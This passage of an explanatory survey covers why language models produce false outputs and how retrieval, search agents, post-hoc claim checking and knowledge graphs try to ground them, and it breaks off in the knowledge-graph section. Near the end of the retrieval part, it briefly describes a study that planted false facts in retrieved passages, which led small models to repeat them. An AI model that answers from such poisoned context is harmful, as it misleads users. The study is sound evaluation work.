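# Grounding large language models in facts: retrieval, knowledge graphs, common sense and perception as remedies for false outputs

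## How a language model comes to say things that are not true

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chat products built on such models. Their answers are fluent but sometimes false. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) cites two legal cases. *Mata v. Avianca* exposed AI-generated citations to nonexistent court cases, and in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* a tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's misinformation.

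Researchers usually call a language model's false output a "hallucination", though they disagree about which false outputs the word covers. Many of the proposed remedies are forms of "grounding", which means tying the model's output to something outside its training text: documents, a database of checked facts, explicit rules of common sense, or images and other contact with the world. Other researchers blame how developers train and score models, and would have models decline to answer more often. Judging between these proposals requires knowing roughly how a model works and the different ways an answer can go wrong.

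### From predicting text to answering questions

Language models of GPT-3's generation were trained on hundreds of billions of words, including millions of web pages and all of English Wikipedia. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how the model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and uses the preceding vectors to compute a probability for every possible next token. The training program then compares this prediction with the token that actually came next. It adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, of which GPT-3 has more than 100 billion, to make that token a little more probable in that context.

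The standard penalty is cross-entropy, which for each token equals −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that followed. Suppose the training text reads "The capital of France is Paris". If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.11; if it gave 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6 and the model is adjusted more. The formula does not take into account whether the text is true, so if the text had read "The capital of France is Lyon", training would have raised the probability of "Lyon" in the same way.

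A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone. Lin describes it as a lossy, biased compression of the training data. A fact repeated on thousands of pages usually survives the compression, but a figure that appears in a single row of a county's statistics may not. When someone asks for that figure, the model still computes probabilities for the next token, so it may give a wrong number.

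After pretraining, a model can continue text, which is not quite the same as answering questions, so developers train it further to make it an assistant. In instruction tuning, they train it on curated pairs of instructions and good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect people's preferences between responses, derive a reward from them, and adjust the model to increase that reward. Both steps change the weights that hold the model's parametric knowledge, rather than adding a filter to the old model. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Gekhman and colleagues, who found that teaching a model new facts during this further training can encourage it to make things up.

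Ordinary conversation does not change a model's weights, which stay fixed once training ends. When a user asks something, the model computes probabilities for the next token, and the product either picks the most probable token every time or draws one at random, weighted by probability. With random draws, the same question can produce different figures. The product may also give the model other material, such as the earlier conversation, a file or search results, which influences the answer without changing the weights. Researchers call an answer closed-book when the model has no search, documents or other tools to draw on.

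### Four wrong answers to one question

A language model asked for the current unemployment rate in Alder County, an invented place where the latest official figure is 5.2%, may give a wrong number. *Knowing When to Ask* (Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a Google paper on connecting models to public statistics, identifies numerical and timely facts as a weak spot. The causes it lists include the probabilistic way models generate text and the thin coverage of such facts in training data.

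The model might answer 4.7%, the sort of number that follows the words "unemployment rate" in text about American counties. This is a fabrication, a claim that neither the training text nor any supplied source supports. Bang and colleagues give a clearer example, in which a user asks about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist, and the model describes its collection of novels.

The model might also answer 2.9% because the local chamber of commerce once printed that incorrect figure in a brochure and dozens of property websites copied it. This is an inherited falsehood, in which the model accurately reproduces training text that was wrong. Retrieved pages can pass on falsehoods in the same way.

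*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) starts from the observation that models trained on conflicting answers tend to prefer the correct one. Some of that preference may reflect how often each answer appears. Suppose half the pages on Alder County give the right rate and the other half are split evenly among five wrong ones. A model that copied these frequencies would give the right figure a probability of 0.5 and each wrong figure 0.1, so the right one would win every pairwise comparison. If the wrong pages all gave the same figure, the two would be equally likely. Adding up all the wrong variants removes this effect. An 86-million-parameter model then still favours the correct answer over random errors 59.0% of the time, while models of 3.5 to 26 million parameters do no better than chance on the main body of text. These models are tiny by current standards,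 but the arithmetic suggests why a falsehood repeated in the same form is more likely to mislead a model than scattered mistakes.

A third possible answer is 3.6%. That was the official rate two years ago, when the developer collected the training text, but the model presents it as the current rate. This is an outdated fact. In an example from Bang and colleagues, a model whose training text ends in September 2023 names Tokyo when a user asks about the latest Summer Olympics, though Paris has since held the Games.

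Finally, suppose the user pastes in the official table, which lists 5.2% for Alder County and 4.4% for the state, and the model answers 4.4% for the county. The model has misreported its source, which is a failure of faithfulness. An answer is faithful if it says only what its supplied or cited source supports, whether or not the source is true. The table might also omit Alder County, and the model might supply a number anyway. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) puts questions about values missing from a supplied document in their own category, separate from questions that test gaps in knowledge or outdated knowledge.

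Misreports are easy to miss when the source is real. In an example from *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a model correctly cites the paper that introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but says the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. The paper requires answers that should not change over time. A misreport can also be a true statement. In another example from Bang and colleagues, a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, the user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model gives the real location, Paris.

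Researchers disagree about which of the four errors count as hallucinations. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes how the definitions diverged. Ji and colleagues first divided hallucinations into "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", Huang and colleagues preferred to distinguish "factuality" from "faithfulness", and Augenstein and colleagues argued that factuality and hallucination are separate concepts. Bang and colleagues also separate the two, defining a hallucination as an output inconsistent with the training data or with the input. By that definition, fabrications and misreports are hallucinations, while inherited falsehoods and outdated facts are failures of factuality.

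The distinction is sound but hard to apply, because evaluators rarely have the training text to check against. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most developers train on it. Fan and colleagues accept the definition but object to using Wikipedia, because a claim that conflicts with it may come from another page in the training data. Instead, they require the model to cite its sources, and they check the citations.

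### TruthfulQA and the falsehoods people repeat

The point that models repeat human falsehoods goes back to *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions, on subjects from health to conspiracy theories, that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The questions target "imitative falsehoods", false answers that are likely given the training text. Lin, Hilton and Evans tested draft questions on the largest GPT-3 model and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They wrote the other 380 without that test.

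The best model gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, against 94% for a human participant with internet access. Surprisingly, larger models generally did worse. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that you smash a mirror, and the largest that you get seven years of bad luck. To check whether the form of the questions was the cause, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each to make ordinary trivia or common-sense questions of the same form. Larger models did better on those, which is fairly good evidence that much of the trouble came from the misconceptions themselves.

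The trend has not lasted. In a 2025 post, *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, the benchmark's creators wrote that the most capable models now often score highest, that the strongest one they tested was probably close to the human baseline, and that training after the text-prediction stage seems to help substantially. But high scores have become hard to interpret. Bang and colleagues found some incorrect reference answers and judged the test saturated because its questions had entered training data. The 2025 post also introduced a version with two answer choices. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) built a simple classifier that uses only surface features of an answer, such as its length and the number of negations. Without seeing the question, it told correct answers from incorrect ones 68.9% of the time, where chance is 50%. It relied mostly on negation,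 which is unsurprising because the correct reply to a misconception often contains a "no".

### What people mean by grounding

Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021), in *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP*, surveyed papers that used the word "grounding" and found that language-technology researchers apply it to any link between text and data, or between text and something that is not text. Cognitive scientists use it more narrowly, for the process by which two speakers establish what they both need to know to communicate. Coelho Mollo and Millière count five senses, including the links between a word and the thing it refers to, between a word and sensory experience, and between words and a store of facts.

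Source grounding, one of three ideas behind proposed remedies for false outputs, ties a statement to an identifiable document or database entry that supports it. For a statement about Alder County, the source would be the statistics office's page. The database may be a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between named things, such as "capital of" between Paris and France.

Everyday knowledge is what people rarely write down, such as the fact that a dropped glass breaks. Chandu and colleagues treat it as a separate stage, beyond consistency with external knowledge. In their example, a person feels cold and asks for a blue coat, and a helper should infer that a warm sweater coat will do but a formal coat will not. Everyday knowledge would rule out an unemployment rate of 140%, but not a plausible one such as 4.7%.

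Perceptual grounding uses images, sound or action to connect words to the things they refer to. A model that can process images could read an unemployment rate from a photographed chart, but a photograph of shuttered shops does not contain that rate.

The table shows which of the four errors each of these remedies could address, but only in principle. It also includes the proposal to reward abstention (declining to answer, or saying that one does not know).

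| Remedy | Fabrication | Inherited falsehood | Outdated fact | Misreport of a source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved documents | If a document has the answer | If the document is right | If the document is current | No; they add text to misreport |
| Knowledge graph | If the graph has the fact | If someone checked the entry | If someone updates the entry | Partly; a single value leaves less to misread |
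| Explicit common sense | Absurd claims only | Where the falsehood breaks an everyday rule | Rarely | Absurd misreadings only |
| Perception | For things one can see or hear | For things one can see or hear | With a recent image or recording | Where the source is an image or chart |
| Rewarding abstention | Yes | Where conflicting text leaves the model uncertain | Where the model registers that the fact may have changed | Where the model is uncertain of its reading |

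Bang and colleagues make a related distinction between two of the rows, in that abstention prevents made-up content but adds no knowledge, while retrieval can add the missing knowledge.

### Counting the errors

A benchmark usually reports a "hallucination rate", and benchmarks divide by different totals. Fan and colleagues count claims. Outside their coding questions, where they judge each response as a whole, they extract the checkable claims from a conversation and compute

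hallucinated claims ÷ extracted and verifiable claims.

A claim counts as hallucinated if the cited work does not exist, is wrongly described, or does not support what the model attributed to it. Suppose a conversation yields 50 checkable claims, of which four have a bad reference and eight have unsupported content, including two with both problems. Then 4 + 8 − 2 = 10 claims are hallucinated, a rate of 20%. A refusal contributes no claims, so it changes neither the number of hallucinated claims nor the total. A model that makes only five claims and hallucinates one also has a rate of 20%.

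Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, count answers to closed-book questions, which they tell the model to attempt only if it is confident. A grader sorts the replies into correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstained, and the rate is

incorrect ÷ (partially correct + incorrect + abstained).

The hallucination rate excludes correct answers from the total. If model A answers 57 of 100 questions correctly and 37 incorrectly, and declines the other 6, it is wrong on 37% of all questions, but its hallucination rate is 37 ÷ (37 + 6), or 86%. The table adds two more invented models.

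| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong ÷ all questions | Wrong ÷ answers that were not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57 | 37 | 6 | 37% | 86% |
| B | 57 | 10 | 33 | 10% | 23% |
| C | 90 | 9 | 1 | 9% | 90% |

Models A and B have the same accuracy, but their rates differ clearly. Model C gives the fewest wrong answers of the three but has the worst rate, because the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. A rate of 90% therefore does not mean that nine answers in ten are false.

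Partially correct answers also affect the rate, because they count toward the total but not as errors. For example, the grader marks an answer of 25 as partially correct if the reference answer is 24.8. If 8 of model A's 37 wrong answers were partially correct instead, its rate would fall to 29 ÷ 43, or 67%.

Jackson and colleagues also report an index that subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones, divides by the total number of questions and multiplies by 100. Models A, B and C would score 20, 47 and 81. Plain accuracy gives credit for a lucky guess but none for an abstention, which some researchers think is a cause of fabrication. The index deducts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. A model that declined every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original test.

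Neither hallucination rate distinguishes between the four errors. If the reference answer is 5.2%, a closed-book test marks 4.7%, 2.9% and 3.6% equally wrong, even though the model made up the 4.7%, copied the 2.9% from a brochure and remembered the 3.6% from two years ago. A claim-based test that checks only citations would accept the 2.9% if the model cited the brochure.

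## The view that models should look facts up in documents

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches relevant text and has the model answer from it. Its supporters argue that a model's weights are a poor place to keep facts. Nobody can read the unemployment rate in Alder County directly from the weights, and correcting it there requires more training, which may disrupt the model's other abilities. People can read a web page or file directly and correct it without retraining the model.

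### The case for keeping facts outside the weights

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its name and most of its arguments. They connected a language model to a searchable copy of Wikipedia, which people can read and edit, and showed that replacing the copy updated the system's answers without retraining. They listed 82 world leadership positions whose holders changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the system who held each one. With the copy from the matching year, it answered 70% correctly for 2016 and 68% for 2018. With the 2018 copy it named only 12% of the 2016 leaders, and with the 2016 copy only 4% of the 2018 leaders.

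Retrieval also gives the user a source to check, such as a link to the statistics office's table. It lets a company have a model answer questions about its refund rules without training the model on them, limit each employee to the files they may see, and delete outdated files. Whoever runs the model still receives the retrieved passages, so a company that wants full privacy has to run the model itself.

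The early results were encouraging. With retrieval, Lewis and colleagues' answer-writing model of 400 million parameters matched the reference answer on 44.5% of a set of real search-engine questions, compared with 34.5% for a model of 11 billion parameters without retrieval. Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) tested retrieval on chat in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*. Raters from their own laboratory found something false in 68.2% of replies from a model without retrieval, and in 9.6% when the model could draw on five retrieved passages. In one conversation about the French footballer Thierry Henry, the model without retrieval generated the false claims that he was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams. However, retrieval also reduced the share of replies that raters found engaging, from 85.5% to 71.2%.

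OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since built search into their chat products. Their models are far stronger than those of 2021 but still benefit from looking things up. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4's accuracy on questions about fast-changing facts was 48.6% without search and 70.1% with it.

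### From a pile of documents to a cited answer

To prepare documents for search, software first splits them into passages, because a long report covers many subjects. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. If a cut falls in the wrong place, a row reading "5.2" can be separated from the heading that names Alder County and the month. Longer passages keep the heading but bring in more irrelevant text.

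The next step is embedding, in which a small language model called an encoder turns each passage into a vector. A companion encoder does the same for the user's question. The similarity score is the dot product of the two vectors, found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. Developers train the encoders on questions paired with passages that answer them, so that such pairs score highly. A question about "joblessness" can then match a passage about "unemployment", even though they share no keyword.

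The software computes the passage vectors in advance and stores them in an index. When a question arrives, it looks for the passages with the highest scores. Comparing the question with all 21 million passages would be slow, so the index uses an approximate method that examines only some of them and occasionally misses the best match.

Older keyword search is still a serious alternative. The standard formula, BM25, ranks passages higher when they share words with the question, especially rare words. When Lewis and colleagues replaced their encoders with BM25, accuracy on the search-engine questions fell from 44.0% to 31.8%, but accuracy at checking factual claims rose slightly, perhaps because those claims are mostly about specific named things. Many systems run both keyword and vector search and merge the rankings, but this does not always help. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*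 (Pandey, 2026) tested the combination on a store holding about 2% of English Wikipedia. The top five passages contained the answer for 16.3% of questions with vector search, 10.5% with keyword search and 14.9% with both.

Because the encoders process the question and the passage separately, their comparison is coarse. A reranker processes the two together, which is more accurate but too slow for millions of passages, so the software applies it only to a shortlist. Google sells a reranker that uses a language model. Google researchers Rashtchian and Juan (2025) point out in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* that even a highly relevant passage may be useless. Their example is a question about which famous laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining that a 404 error means the server cannot find the page is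 very relevant but does not contain the answer.

The software then pastes the best passages into the prompt (the text the model receives), together with the question and usually an instruction to answer only from the passages. Adding more passages can make false replies more common. In one of Shuster and colleagues' systems, going from five passages to 25 raised the share of replies with false content from 7.9% to 19.8%.

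To produce citations, the software labels each passage with a number or address and instructs the model to put the right label after each claim. The model predicts these labels like any other text, so it can attach the wrong one. The software can easily catch invented sources by checking that each label belongs to a passage it supplied. Checking that the passage supports the claim is harder, because a person or a program has to read both. A closed-book model can also write citations, but there is no list of supplied passages to check them against.

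### The original formula

Lewis and colleagues did not simply paste all the passages into one prompt. Their model considered each passage separately, and they combined the results:

p(*y* | *x*) ≈ Σ p(*z* | *x*) · p(*y* | *x*, *z*)

Here *x* is the question, *y* a possible answer and *z* a retrieved passage, and the sum runs over the top few passages. The weight of a passage, p(*z* | *x*), is e raised to its similarity score, scaled so that the weights add up to 1. p(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the probability the model gives to the answer, given the question and that passage.

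Suppose a question about unemployment in Alder County has the vector (2, 1). The search returns a page from the statistics office with the vector (1, 1), a chamber of commerce brochure with (1, 0), and a news item about the county fair with (0, 1). The statistics office's page scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. These numbers are invented, and real vectors have hundreds of entries.

| Passage | Score | Weight | Probability of "5.2%" | Probability of "2.9%" |
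|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics office: the rate is 5.2% | 3 | 0.665 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Brochure: the rate is 2.9% | 2 | 0.245 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| News item: the county fair drew a crowd | 1 | 0.090 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The probability of "5.2%" is 0.665 × 0.90 + 0.245 × 0.05 + 0.090 × 0.10, or about 0.62. The same sum for "2.9%" gives about 0.24, so the correct answer is more likely. But if the brochure's wording were closer to the question and the top two scores swapped, "2.9%" would get 0.61 and "5.2%" only 0.26. The score measures how well a passage matches the question, so a false passage can score as high as a true one.

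Training applies the usual penalty, −ln *p*, to the combined probability of the correct answer, so nobody has to mark which passage was right. If the official page makes "5.2%" likely, raising that page's weight lowers the penalty, so training adjusts the question encoder to give such pages higher scores. Lewis and colleagues kept the passage encoder fixed because changing it would have required recomputing the index. On the search-engine questions, training the question encoder raised accuracy from 41.2% to 44.0%.

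They also tried recomputing the sum for every token, so that one answer could draw on several passages. Given the word "Hemingway", this version wrote a quiz clue naming two of his novels, and the weight moved from one passage to another as it reached each title. This flexibility seems to make false content more common. Shuster and colleagues found false content in 17.0% of replies from the token-by-token version, nearly twice the rate of the version that uses one passage per candidate reply.

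Most current products put all the passages into one prompt and don't compute an explicit sum. How much each passage counts then depends on processing inside the model, so nobody can read off its weight as they can in the table.

### Search agents

The pipeline described so far searches once, using the user's own words. In a current search agent, the model controls the search. It can answer directly or write its own query in a format that the surrounding software recognises. The software runs the search and adds the results to the model's prompt. The model can then open a page, write another query or answer.

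For Alder County, an agent might search for "Alder County unemployment rate", open the top page, and find the 3.6% figure, dated two years earlier. It could then add the current year to the query and find the official table with 5.2%. With only one search, it would have stopped at the outdated page.

In Hu and colleagues' formal description of the loop, the model writes a query *s*ᵢ in round *i* and receives a set of documents *D*ᵢ. It stops when it treats the evidence as sufficient or when its budget runs out, and after *T* rounds it answers from everything collected, *D*₁ ∪ … ∪ *D*_T. An error can enter at any stage. The query may contain the wrong year, or a good query may return only outdated pages. The model may also misread the right page or follow a different one. To distinguish the last two errors, Hu and colleagues run the model again with only the right pages. If it answers correctly,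 the other pages had misled it.

*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) tested agents built on small open models. Each search listed five results with a title and a 500-character preview, and the agent could open any page. After 20 rounds the software prompted the agent for an answer. In some runs the conversation already contained a wrong answer, as when an employee asks a company's assistant to recheck a refund rule it got wrong. When the researchers put the page with the correct answer at the top of the first results list, the agents often did not open it. Listing 20 results per search instead of five raised the share of answer-containing pages retrieved by 8.6 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only about half a point, well within the margin of error. One agent used up its searches and gave no answer in 19 of 51 runs, even with the decisive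 passage already in its prompt.

Repeated search can also build on an early mistake. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence (2026)* describes chemistry questions on which an agent retrieves text about a similar but irrelevant family of compounds and then bases its later queries on that text. GPT-5 did this least often of the models tested, on 11.1% of questions. Accuracy also depends on the quality of the search engine. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 was substantially less accurate with outside search tools than with OpenAI's own.

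### Checking the claims after writing

Retrieval can also come after the answer. The best-known procedure is the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), built to grade long answers. As Fan and colleagues describe it, a language model first splits the answer into small claims that make sense on their own. For example, "At 5.2%, unemployment in Alder County is below the state's 4.4%" becomes three claims: the county's rate is 5.2%, the state's is 4.4%, and the county's is lower. Splitting helps here because the two figures are right but the comparison is wrong.

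For each claim, the model writes a Google query and uses the results to write the next one. After five searches, it marks the claim as supported or not. SAFE's weakness is that it works from the short snippets on the results page. It may reject a true claim if the evidence is in a table or footnote further down the linked page, and it may accept a false one if the snippet is ambiguous.

The checker that Fan and colleagues built for their benchmark retrieves full pages and PDFs. It collects up to five sources per search, stopping once a language model rates the evidence as sufficient. It then splits the texts into blocks and uses embeddings to select the most relevant 1,500 words or so. It gives separate verdicts on the reference and on the content, and passes claims it cannot settle to a language model with its own web search.

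Two postgraduate students took about ten hours to check more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. They agreed 92.5% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The new checker matched their consensus on 87.9% of claims, an OpenAI model with web search on 84.9%, and SAFE on 81.8%. The new checker's lead over SAFE comes to only about seven or eight verdicts, so the ranking is tentative, but the lead is what one would expect from reading whole documents.

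A product could run such a check before showing an answer, and remove or rewrite any claims that fail. These answers contained about 12 claims each, and each claim could take up to five searches, so checking one answer could take about 60 searches. A verdict of "not supported" means only that the search found no support, so a true but obscure claim can fail the check. A false claim can also pass if it is popular.

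### When the search finds the evidence and when it misses

How much retrieval helps depends on how often it finds the evidence and on what the model does when it does not. If *h* is the share of questions for which the search finds enough evidence, then

P(correct) = *h* · P(correct | found) + (1 − *h*) · P(correct | missed).

The same formula works for wrong answers. In the following invented example, a model sometimes declines to answer.

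| Situation | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Search finds the evidence | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| Search misses the evidence | 25% | 55% | 20% |

If the search succeeds for 70% of questions, the model answers 0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 25% = 67% correctly, up from 40% without search. But it also gives wrong answers to 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 55% = 23.5% of questions, up from 20%. With these numbers, search improves accuracy when it succeeds more than 25% of the time, but it reduces wrong answers only when it succeeds more than 78% of the time. Between those rates, users get more right answers and more wrong ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. An index that subtracts wrong answers from right ones would still rise from 20 to 43.5, but a hospital might prefer the model without search because it declines to answer more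 often.

The case in the last row of the table is worse than no search for two reasons. First, a model given passages declines to answer less often, even when the passages do not contain the answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's hardly changed. Rashtchian and Juan report that, in the same research, Google's smaller Gemma model gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no passages and 66.1% with insufficient ones. Some of that increase may reflect harder questions, since a search is more likely to fail on an obscure subject.

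Those models are two years old, but the problem persists in some newer ones. When Pagadala and colleagues supplied passages on the right topic that lacked the answer, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano still committed to an answer 98.6% of the time, while Google's Gemma 4 did so only 41.8% of the time. Most of these conversations also contained an earlier wrong answer, which may have made the models more likely to repeat it.

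The other reason is that irrelevant text can displace a correct answer the model would have given without it. Pandey tested a model with 7 billion parameters that could answer 18.5% of the questions alone. Retrieval raised accuracy by 8.0 points on the other 81.5% but lowered it by 51.2 points on the questions the model could already answer, for a net change of 0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2, or about −3 points. This is close to a worst case, because the model was small, the search usually missed the relevant text, and the scoring rule penalized wordy answers. Web search improved the results of all 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested, though on questions chosen because the facts change quickly.

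Finding the evidence doesn't guarantee a correct answer either, which is why the table's second row has 10% wrong. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) traced the computation inside an 8-billion-parameter model. Its wrong answers tended to involve shallower processing. The researchers attribute this to the model matching a passage's surface wording without using the full question to constrain the answer.

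A system can check whether the passages suffice before answering, and search again or decline if they do not. Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to make this judgment, and its results matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. Declining whenever the passages fall short would be too strict, because the larger models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, by filling gaps from parametric knowledge or sometimes by luck. Joren and colleagues combined the judgment with the model's own confidence to decide when to answer, which raised accuracy on the questions it answered by up to about ten points.

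Such a check does not catch a passage that contains the wrong answer. Joren and colleagues count passages as sufficient if they support some plausible answer, whether or not it is true, so the brochure's 2.9% would pass. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested for this problem in three small models told to decline if the passages lacked the information. The models answered at most 1% of the questions when he removed the passages with the answer. When he instead planted a false name, date or number in one of those passages, they answered 41.6%, usually with the planted falsehood.

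## The view that facts should be stored in knowledge graphs

A document search can return the brochure's 2.9% as readily as the official 5.2%. Supporters of knowledge graphs would store the rate once, in a database entry with a source attached, and have the model look it up there. Among them are Denny Vrandečić, who co-founded the free, volunteer-edited knowledge graph Wikidata, and R. V. Guha, who founded Google's collection of public statistics, Data Commons. Many other supporters work on the semantic web, a long-running effort to publish data that programs can process without interpreting prose.

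### The case for one entry per fact

*Large Language Models, Knowledge Graphs and Search Engines* (Hogan, Vrandečić and colleagues, 2025) shows how three language models answered when asked which winners of the Turing Award, a prize in computing, were born in Latin America. The right answer was Manuel Blum, from Venezuela. One model added a man who never won the award, another added Silvio Micali, who was born in Italy, and the third answered that there were no such winners. An assistant with web search was asked for fellows of the ACM, a computing society, from Latin America, and named three people, none of them on the society's official list of four. Asked for fellows from Europe, it gave five correct names out of 201, and no more when the researchers insisted on a complete list.

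If a graph contains the society's list, a query returns all 201, because the software retrieves every entry that matches. An editor who finds a mistake corrects one entry, and the next query returns the new value, however many property websites have copied the wrong figure. Wikidata also lets editors attach a reference, a date and a rank to each statement, so an entry for Alder County could hold both the 3.6% from two years ago and the current 5.2%, each with its date and a link to the statistics office.

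Queries are predictable too. Hogan and colleagues point out that one can prove that queries for "countries that are islands" and "islands that are countries" return the same list from any graph. Nobody can prove this about a language model's answers to the two questions. Queries also take little computing power, since most run on a single processor core.

*Research Trends for the Interplay between Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs* (2024) goes further and proposes leaving facts already stored in a graph out of the training text, so that a smaller model could specialise in language. But language ability and factual knowledge may not be easy to separate, since people use a good deal of factual knowledge to understand a sentence.

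Supporters mostly concede that the graphs have serious weaknesses. The abstract for the Knowledge Graph Conference's *Keynote Session* (2023) describes both technologies as having "incurable weaknesses", brittleness in graphs and hallucination in language models. Vrandečić (2024), in *How Knowledge Representation is changing in a world of Large Language Models*, counted 1.6 billion statements about 115 million items in Wikidata, a tiny fraction of what people have written on the web. Few people can write a formal query, and graphs are poor at explanations, such as why New Zealand lost the 2023 Rugby World Cup final. Most supporters therefore want the graph to hold the facts and the model to handle the language.

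### Running a question on five triples

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object. Here is a graph of five triples:

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Manuel Blum | won | Turing Award |
| Silvio Micali | won | Turing Award |
| Manuel Blum | born in | Caracas |
| Caracas | part of | Venezuela |
| Venezuela | part of | Latin America |

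The object of one triple can be the subject of another, so a program can follow links from Blum to Caracas and on to Latin America. *Knowledge Graph-extended Retrieval Augmented Generation for Question Answering* (2025) names SPARQL as an example of the specialised languages in which people query such graphs. In slightly simplified SPARQL, "Which Turing Award winners were born in Latin America?" becomes:

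```
SELECT ?who WHERE {
  ?who  won             TuringAward .
  ?who  bornIn/partOf*  LatinAmerica .
}
```

`?who` is a blank for the software to fill. The first condition requires a "won" link to the Turing Award, which Blum and Micali both have. The second requires a path to Latin America made of one "born in" link followed by "part of" links, and the asterisk means there can be any number of these. Blum's path runs through Caracas and Venezuela, so he qualifies. Micali has no "born in" link, so the software drops him and returns only Manuel Blum.

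The answer is correct, but partly by luck. The software dropped Micali because the graph lacks his birthplace, and it would also have dropped a winner from Chile whose birthplace was missing. A query's answer is complete only with respect to the facts in the graph.

A query for Turing Award winners born in Africa would return an empty list. Supporters count this as a strength, because the software does not make up a name. But an empty list may mean either that no such winner exists or that nobody has entered one in the graph. Semantic-web researchers therefore follow the open-world assumption, under which a missing triple is not necessarily false. A chatbot could accurately say that it found no record of a winner born in Africa, but the graph would not support the claim that there has never been one.

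Before running the query, the software must work out which entry each name refers to, a step called entity linking. Wikidata gives every item its own identifier, so Caracas the city is Q1533 and *Caracas*, an album by the saxophonist Lou Donaldson, is Q5037560. A typical linker collects all the entries with a matching name and picks the one that best fits the rest of the question. The words "born in", for example, favour the city. Sometimes the question doesn't give enough information to choose, as with "Who is the mayor of Springfield?", and the software has to ask which Springfield the user means. If it guesses wrong, the user gets a true, sourced fact about the wrong town.

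A schema defines the kinds of things and relations a graph can contain. Data Commons extends Schema.org, a vocabulary that more than 40 million websites use, so that it can combine tables from agencies that use different formats. Rules can also add facts. For example, a rule can derive that Blum was born in Venezuela from "Blum, born in, Caracas" and "Caracas, part of, Venezuela". Other rules flag likely mistakes, such as a Turing Award entry with no year.

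### Connecting the graph to the model

Early work often trained the graph's facts into the model. Developers added the facts to the training text, labelled names in the text with their graph entries, or trained the model together with vectors that represented the graph. *Give Us the Facts* (2023) surveys this work and recommends extending it to large language models. But these methods still store the facts in the weights, so every edit to the graph means retraining. *KoRe* (2026) raises the same objection to storing facts in small add-on modules.

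More recent systems usually keep the graph outside the model and have the model write queries to it. Vrandečić considers language models good at translating questions into formal languages such as SPARQL. One of his examples is a request for the world's ten largest cities with a female mayor. The query has to find cities with their populations and mayors, keep those whose mayor is a woman, sort them by population and return the top ten. A model that writes the query from memory may use an identifier that does not exist or that belongs to something else. ChatKBQA, a 2023 system cited in *Unifying Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs* (2023), addresses this by drafting the query, then searching the graph for the right entries to put into it. A query that runs without errors can still return wrong answers. If the model omits the condition that the mayor is still in office, for example,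 the list may include cities whose female mayor has left.

The model can also move through the graph one link at a time. For the Turing Award question, the software would start at the award and give the model the available relations. The model would choose "won", receive a list of winners, choose "born in" for each, and continue until it had an answer. It does not need the schema in advance, but choosing a link at every step is slow. Such systems usually save time by following only the most promising links, so with dozens of winners to choose from, the model could discard Blum before it reached his birthplace.

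Another option is to retrieve a subgraph, the triples around the entries named in the question, and paste it into the prompt as text. Hogan and colleagues give the example of a user who wants ACM fellows at American universities. The software could supply a triple stating that the ACM is a computer science organisation, along with a list of American universities. This is retrieval-augmented generation with triples instead of passages, and it has some of the same problems. A country's entry may have thousands of links, so the software has to choose among them, and the model can still misread what it receives. *KoRe* converts the triples into a compact code instead of text.

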